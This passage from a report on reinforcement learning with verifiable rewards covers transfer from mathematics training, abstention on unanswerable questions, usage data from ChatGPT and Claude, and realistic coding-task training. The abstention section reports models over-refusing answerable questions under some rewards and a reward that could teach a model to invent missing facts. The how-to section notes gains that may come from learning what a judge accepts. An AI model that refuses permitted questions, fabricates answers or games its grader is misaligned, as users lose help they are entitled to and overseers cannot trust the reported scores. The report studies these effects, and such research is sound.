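Adding more verifiable problems might not close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts from several subjects, scored 65.0 on Arena-Hard. A second stage of training was more effective. Yin and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with a verifier and then on chat with a reward model, and it scored 80.3 on Arena-Hard and 83.2 on MATH500, although its 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2 was well below the score for chat training alone. These models did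 not write long chains of reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that do.

### The same mathematics problems with different models

Transfer from mathematics also depends on the model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems with GRPO. They tested both models on 14 tasks outside mathematics, and on eight of them one model's score rose while the other's fell. The table shows some of the scores before and after training.

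| Task | Qwen3-14B-Base | Gemma-3-12B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Programming contests (CodeContests) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
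| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

The problems and the reward were the same, so the opposite movements must come from differences between the models, unless they were due to chance. The comparison doesn't establish that the model family is responsible, because the Qwen model is a base model and the Gemma model had already been trained to follow instructions. That difference could matter more than which company made each model.

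Both models got worse at following precise instructions, at detecting hallucinations, and on two safety tests. Scores fell by 6.6 to 8.4 points for Qwen and by 1.0 to 1.7 for Gemma. These losses fit the idea that training on a narrow set of problems weakens skills that those problems do not exercise.

To explain the different outcomes, Cheng and colleagues propose that a model picks a strategy and then carries it out, and that training mainly changes which strategies it picks. In their idealised theory, the model drops all but the strategies that work most widely on related training problems, and keeps those in their original proportions relative to one another.

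For example, the same mathematics training can help one model on a different task and hurt another. Suppose the training favours strategies A and B, while the other task requires B or C. One model initially uses A, B, C and D for 20%, 30%, 10% and 40% of its attempts, so it picks a suitable strategy 40% of the time. After training, only A and B remain, and the share of B rises to 30/50, or 60%. Another model starts with 30%, 20%, 40% and 10%, so its chance of picking a suitable strategy falls from 60% to 20/50, or 40%.

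The Qwen model's responses partly support this account. In 16 attempts per question, the model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies after training, down from 3.24 before. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies may have been new or just rare before training, and 16 attempts are too few to distinguish the two.

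When the researchers added some of the missing problems, 5,000 in programming, to Qwen's training data, its score on CodeContests rose from 23.6 to 30.2. But its score for following instructions fell further, from 59.6 to 56.7, even with the more varied training data.

Mathematics may also be a poor choice if the goal is broad transfer. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1,000 problems from one of six areas at a time. Mathematics was among the areas that transferred least. Training on it improved accuracy on simulation tasks by 5.0 percentage points, compared with 14.6 for training on questions about tables. All six areas had checkable answers, so a curator could broaden a training suite considerably without a new kind of grader.

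### Missing problems, the reward or the starting model

Poor abstention could come from a lack of unanswerable problems in the training data, from a reward that gives nothing for abstaining, or from habits the model had before reinforcement learning. The first two causes are hard to separate. If a curator added unanswerable problems but the verifier accepted only numbers, every rollout would earn 0 and the model would learn nothing from them. If the curator took reference answers from a majority vote among models, as Moshkov and colleagues did for converted proofs, training could reward a model for inventing the missing fact.

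Unanswerable problems are useful only if the reward counts abstention as correct. A simple reward can be enough. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained models on a set with about 60% unanswerable questions and rewarded both correct answers and correct abstentions. Abstention improved, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 2 percentage points.

In *Abstain-R1* (2026), Liang, Zhai and Kang varied the data and the reward separately. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on worked examples, then trained it with GRPO on a mixture with about 30% unanswerable questions. The model earned part of the reward for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable question and the rest for correctly explaining what was missing. In some versions, it also lost reward for refusing an answerable question.

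| Version | Correct on answerable questions | Refused answerable questions | Refused unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| No unanswerable training data | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Unanswerable data, no penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Unanswerable data, penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| Unanswerable data, penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

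The model almost stopped refusing when it was trained without unanswerable questions. With them, changing only the penalty varied the share of answerable questions it refused from 20% to 36%. Refusals therefore depend on both the problems and the reward. Liang and colleagues say that their method preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the original model. But the version trained without unanswerable questions answered 10 percentage points more of the answerable ones correctly, a much larger gap than the loss Shi and colleagues found on most of their tests.

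A reward can also encourage abstention by giving partial credit for "I don't know". If that credit is 0.3, for example, a model scores higher on average by abstaining when its chance of being right is below 30%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate credit substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

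The starting model already has some ability to refuse unanswerable questions. Liang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct before any training and found that putting five worked examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised its refusals of unanswerable questions from 9% to 59%. Refusals of answerable questions rose only from 19% to 23%, so the model had not simply become more willing to refuse everything. Practice on unanswerable problems may therefore mostly teach a model when to use an ability it already has.

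Training a model to imitate another model's reasoning can reduce abstention about as much as reinforcement learning does. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, counted how many factual questions different models left unanswered. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136, a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning left 102, and a version trained with reinforcement learning left 103. The three models had similar accuracy on the questions they all attempted, so better knowledge doesn't explain the extra attempts.

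Training a model to imitate another model's reasoning can thus reduce abstention as much as reinforcement learning does. But DeepSeek-R1, which supplied the reasoning, was itself trained with verifiable rewards, and the models that learned from it may have picked up its tendency not to abstain. If so, the choice of training problems for one model can affect other models that never trained on those problems.

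## Comparing the surviving problems with what people ask of AI

If a model rarely admits that a question is unanswerable, or gives mediocre advice, the importance of that weakness depends partly on how often people ask such questions or seek advice. According to the rough picture from usage data published by AI companies, mathematics, the main subject of the open training suites, makes up a small share of requests, and many common requests have no single right answer.

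### What people ask ChatGPT

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model sorted each message into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. Messages often need that context. For example, "10 more" means nothing by itself but is clear after a request for three activities to do with teenagers. None of the researchers read the messages, so they tested the classifier on public conversations that humans had also labeled.

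The table shows the four largest categories and a few others. The last column is an inference from the category descriptions, not a result of the study.

| Category | Share of messages | Could a program check the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific information | 18.3% | Often |
| Editing or critiquing the user's text | 10.6% | Rarely |
| Tutoring or teaching | 10.2% | Sometimes |
| How-to advice | 8.5% | Rarely |
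| Computer programming | 4.2% | Often, if there are tests |
| Mathematical calculation | 3.0% | Usually |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | No |
| Data analysis | 0.4% | Sometimes |

Training datasets have a very different mix. In Guru, which covers six areas, 59% of the problems are mathematics and 20% are coding problems. Big-Math and the DAPO dataset contain only mathematics. Even if every tutoring message to ChatGPT were about mathematics, the subject's share of messages would reach only about 13%.

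Answer-format filters explain only part of the difference. Chatterji and colleagues define information-seeking as asking for facts that should be the same for every user, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. A program could check the answers to many of these questions against a reference, yet the questions are mostly absent from the suites, probably because curators want problems that require reasoning. Practical guidance depends on the user. A good workout plan for one runner could injure another, so a reference answer would be of little use.

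Writing requests are also hard to check because they usually have many acceptable responses. About two-thirds of them ask ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarise text that the user has supplied.

The study probably undercounts schoolwork. It excludes users who gave their age as under 18 and everyone on ChatGPT's education plan, and both groups may ask about mathematics more than other users do. It also excludes business accounts. Each conversation contributed only one message, so a long exchange about a programming error counted no more than a quick question about the weather.

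A category's share of messages can also fall while its use grows. Technical help, which includes mathematics and programming, fell from 12% of messages in July 2024 to about 5% a year later. Over roughly the same period, total daily messages rose from 451 million to 2.6 billion, so the number of technical messages more than doubled.

### Newer figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

Practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses of ChatGPT in 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Multimedia requests, such as creating or analysing an image, had grown to 7.8% of messages. People were more than twice as likely at work as outside work to ask for a finished piece of work or a completed task.

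These figures cover only accounts that individuals manage. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which extends the records to September 2026, excludes company accounts and the coding product Codex. OpenAI cautions that the data therefore probably underrepresents business and technical use.

Technical work makes up a larger share of use for Claude, Anthropic's model, than for ChatGPT. The Decoder reports that coding made up 35% of Claude use in a sample from February 2026, compared with the 4.2% for programming in the ChatGPT study. Chatterji and colleagues attribute a similar gap in earlier data partly to different users and partly to different counting, since the Claude figures they used covered only conversations that might involve a work task.

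In its June report on the economic effects of AI, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations from ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for longer tasks, by what Claude produced. Explanations were the most common output, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work accounted for about a sixth.

Work conversations most often produced documents and reports (20%), while personal ones most often produced explanations (25%) and recommendations (22%). Mathematics was more typical of coursework. PPC Land reports that coursework's share of Claude conversations fell from 19% to 12% in the February sample, partly because students in several large countries were on holiday.

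Anthropic also rated how much Claude had to decide for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Mathematics, translation, and questions and answers scored low. Apps, websites, games and presentations scored high because the model has to choose among many acceptable designs. Problems with short, checkable answers therefore resemble the requests that leave the model the least to decide about what to produce, even when the reasoning is difficult.

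Averages over all users can hide large differences between groups. Data analysis was 0.4% of ChatGPT messages, but it was 33.7% of Claude sessions in a study of research use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). A training suite that matched average use would still not match scientists' use well.

### Public chat logs and company records

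Outside researchers can't inspect the conversations behind the company figures, but they can read public logs from other settings. WildChat contains about a million conversations that people agreed to share in return for using a chatbot built on OpenAI's models. LMSYS-Chat-1M, which is about the same size, comes partly from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of different models. Someone trying a free demonstration has less reason to paste in a contract or continue a project from last week.

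Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that public datasets lean towards casual use. It also acknowledges that company reports describe real use but often cover the company's questions rather than those of outside researchers. Anthropic tried to reduce this problem by letting three outside groups design their own studies of its data, but it still ran the data collection, and the groups saw only aggregate results.

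Public logs differ from company records more for some kinds of request than for others. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) found that how-to requests were about as common in the public logs WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M as in ChatGPT. Public logs may therefore be adequate for estimating how often people ask for advice, but less so for estimating how often they ask for help with office work or long projects.

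### Prompts inside software

Many requests to language models come from programs rather than people typing into a chat window. For example, a shop's software might send each customer complaint to a model with the same instructions for sorting it. In *Prompts in the Wild*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026) collected 57,640 different prompts of this kind from public code on GitHub.

In the study, 89.2% of the prompts included supporting context, such as a document, a conversation or a table. In 94% of those cases, the context changed each time the program ran, so about 84% of all the prompts had a slot for new material. A competition problem usually gives everything specific to it in a few sentences. The solver needs to know some mathematics but does not have to find the relevant paragraph in a long report or decide which of two conflicting documents is out of date.

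A request that includes context can still have one right answer. For instance, a program can check whether a model has copied the correct total from an invoice. The most common tasks were question answering, general text generation, information extraction and summarisation, which together made up over 48% of the data. A verifier could check answers for at least extraction and some question answering, so curators could add many requests with context before they needed a more flexible grader.

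The prompts also averaged 2.28 constraints each, such as a word limit or a ban on adding comments. About 27% had none and nearly 14% had five or more. In a typical mathematics suite, the only comparable instruction is to put the answer in a box. This difference may matter because both models in the Qwen and Gemma comparison became worse at following precise instructions after training on mathematics.

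These percentages count each prompt once, however often it is used, so a prompt in an abandoned student project counts as much as one that runs a million times a day. Basmov and colleagues searched only public Python code that called a model in one of two common ways, and left out prompts designed for agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps with tools. A language model assigned the labels. In a manual check, it was right about the language and type of the context 97% of the time, but about the type of output only 60% of the time.

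### Work tasks and benchmarks

Work is easier to compare because governments already classify it. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with 1,016 US occupations. Benchmarks test models rather than train them, but developers often build training tasks in the same style, so the results are indirect evidence about training.

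The researchers used O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks and activities in each occupation. They sampled 10,288 benchmark tasks, taking at most a few hundred from most benchmarks so that very large ones did not dominate the results. A language model then matched each task to the relevant areas of work and skills. On a sample of 90 tasks, the model and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

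The benchmarks mostly tested computer and mathematical work, which the study puts at 7.6% of US employment. Other kinds of work that people do largely on computers received little attention:

| Area of work | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues argue that developers favour areas where tasks are easy to describe and results are easy to verify. This explanation is plausible and fits the reasons curators give for their filters, but the study did not test it against others. For example, benchmark developers are mostly programmers and may write about the work they know.

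Employment is also an imperfect measure of what people ask of AI. In Anthropic's June figures, computer and mathematical occupations account for about 30% of Claude use but 4% of US employment. (Wang and colleagues' study puts the employment share at 7.6%, so the two sources evidently count employment differently.) Management accounts for 7% of employment and 4% of Claude sessions. The benchmarks' emphasis on computing therefore partly matches actual use, at least for Claude, although management's share of the benchmarks is even smaller than its share of Claude use.

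Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, started from how people use AI instead of from employment. They used a survey of Danish workers and records of Claude use to identify six things that people commonly want from a model: summarising, technical help, reviewing work, organising data, generating text and finding information. They looked for a benchmark that tested each one realistically, but selected benchmarks for only four.

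### The properties of problems and requests

The surviving problems differ from real requests in more than subject. The problem about the school's pencils includes every number the solver needs. A school secretary might instead upload last year's supply orders and write, "We ran out of pencils in March. How many should I order this time?" The arithmetic is no harder, but the answer depends on the budget and the number of pupils, which the secretary has not mentioned. Several answers would be reasonable, and the secretary might next ask for an email to the supplier.

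The table compares the surviving problems with the requests people make of AI on five properties. "Measured" means someone counted the property in at least some of the data.

| Property | Surviving problems | Requests in use |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | Nearly always, because the rules require it | Often not, judging by the amount of editing and advice (inferred) |
| Complete information | Usually; an audit of OpenMathReasoning removed 2.6% of problems mainly because they were incomplete (measured) | Often not, since users leave things out (inferred) |
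| A single question | Usually, because most curators drop multi-part questions | Often not; the median chat that produced a blog post or article with Claude had 13 rounds (measured for that output only) |
| No attachments | Usually, because text-only suites drop problems that need a figure or table | Often not; 89.2% of prompts in software included context (measured) |
| Medium difficulty for the model | Often, because curators select by pass rate (measured for the filtering model) | Probably mixed, with many easy requests (inferred) |

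The evidence about use is weakest for the first two rows, because none of these studies counted how many requests have exactly one right answer or how many lack necessary information. The topic of a request is a poor substitute for those counts, because a medical question can ask for a textbook fact or can be impossible to answer safely without another number, like the question about the dog's prednisone.

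The difference in difficulty is deliberate, because curators leave out tasks a model already does well, even if people ask for them often. Pass rates would also be hard to measure for most requests.

None of these studies applies one classifier to both training suites and records of use, so any overall comparison has to combine figures obtained in different ways. A direct comparison looks feasible, because Chatterji and colleagues published most of their classification prompts and released labels for 100,000 WildChat messages, and anyone can download Big-Math. Another team could run the same prompts on the training problems.

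Using a classifier to look for the properties in the table would be more useful than sorting by topic, because nearly every problem in Big-Math would count as mathematical calculation or tutoring. It would also help to have people check a sample of the classifier's labels for both kinds of data.

### Whether a training suite needs to resemble use

A curator could reply that a suite is practice material and need not resemble the requests a model will receive. RLVR is only one stage of training, and both DeepSeek and *Olmo 3* also used general requests. Skills can also carry over, as Yin and colleagues found with mathematics and chat.

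Records of use are also a questionable target. People mostly ask for things they expect a model to do well, so the records partly reflect how developers trained earlier models. They go out of date too. Anthropic says in its June report that most use of Claude was conversational a year earlier, but that sessions now increasingly consist of long tasks the model does by itself. A suite that copied the 2025 records would have contained few such tasks.

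The frequency of a request also doesn't measure its importance. A wrong answer to a rare medical question can do more harm than a clumsy sentence in each of a thousand emails. A curator who sampled requests in proportion to their frequency would include very few of the cases where an error does the most harm.

These are good reasons not to copy the mix of topics in the usage records, but they are less convincing as a defence of the properties that the surviving problems share. If every verifiable problem has complete information, the model must learn in another stage of training to ask for missing information, and the experiments on abstention showed that RLVR can weaken this habit. Outsiders can check whether an open model's training includes such practice in another stage, but they can't check this for most commercial models.

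One way to test the reply is to train a model on a common kind of request and see whether it still has something to learn. Chang and colleagues did this with how-to advice. They used a language model to extract 351,162 sets of instructions from 980,000 web pages on 14 topics. Each item has a goal, a list of resources and a reference procedure of 5 to 15 steps. A small judge model compares a new set of instructions with the reference and checks for any failure that would keep the user from reaching the goal.

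For example, one item asks how to sell a share of a jointly owned apartment. The reference procedure includes waiting 30 days for the other owners to decide whether to buy it. A model left out this step, so its instructions failed even though the other steps looked sensible. Different wording or a harmless extra step would not count as a failure.

Reinforcement learning with this judge raised three models' scores by more than 10 points on a separate set of how-to questions, without systematic losses on 12 standard tests. The models could therefore still learn to give better instructions after their earlier training. However, the same judge scored both the training answers and the how-to test, and it agreed with human annotators only 80.5% of the time, so part of the gain may come from learning what the judge accepts.

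Even this project had to exclude many requests, including creative tasks, anything that involves clicking through a program's menus, and instructions that depend on particular named people, places or products. These rules would exclude a user's question about how to change the privacy settings on a particular phone, because it involves both menus and a named product. A language model also rewrote each goal to be as specific as possible, which narrowed the range of acceptable answers.

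### Realistic coding tasks with checkable results

Newer training suites for code resemble everyday work more closely. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. In 1,000 of them, the model had to make a specific change to a real software project. In the other 700, it had to produce something by typing commands in a working computer environment.

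These tasks differ from the competitive programming problems that many earlier pipelines used. Each task comes with a whole project and may list many requirements, including things that must not change. The model works in steps and can't see the tests that grade the new behaviour, so its own tests are its only evidence that the work is correct.

The grader gives partial credit, a possible answer to one of the problems that led Albalak and colleagues to drop multi-part questions. The reward is

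$$R = g \times \frac{\text{requested checks passed}}{\text{all requested checks}}$$

where g is 1 if everything that worked before still works, and 0 otherwise. A rollout that passes 3 of 12 checks earns 0.25. One that passes all 12 but breaks an existing feature earns nothing, so the model can't gain by trading old features for new ones.

Partial credit also makes hard tasks more useful, because even when every rollout in a group fails, some may pass more checks than others, and that difference can provide a training signal. A curator could therefore keep some tasks that the model never completes, which an ordinary pass-rate filter would remove.

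Mehta and colleagues tested the model on six outside benchmarks before and after training.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The overall improvement is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but some of the individual gains are uncertain. On SWE-Marathon, which requires building complete systems over several hours, the model solved five tasks, up from one. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revised version of Terminal-Bench 3, so those two results are not independent. The researchers ran each test only once. They also work for Surge AI, which supplied the training tasks.

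The researchers also compared the original and trained models' attempts at tasks that only the trained model had solved. In one pair, the original model built nearly all of a feature with 20 listed requirements but put two functions in the wrong place, and it passed 121 of the 137 tests of the new behaviour. The trained model put the functions where the instructions said and passed every test. In other pairs, the trained model tested more kinds of input or took more care to preserve existing features. The researchers conclude that it learned to finish its work more carefully, although they chose the pairs from its successes and did not study its remaining failures in the same way.

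The experiment doesn't establish that realism caused the gains, because it didn't include a comparison run on the same number of self-contained coding problems. Partial credit, expert writing or additional practice with coding tools could each explain part of the gains. The experiment also tested the model only on code. However, Mehta and colleagues cite earlier work by their group in which training on office tasks, with no software engineering, raised another model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. Practice on realistic tasks can therefore carry over to a different kind of work.

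Each task still has a precise specification and a result that a program can check, and the model cannot ask a client when something is unclear. An expert would have to turn a complaint that a website feels slow into specific requirements, such as a maximum loading time for each page, before a suite like this could include it.
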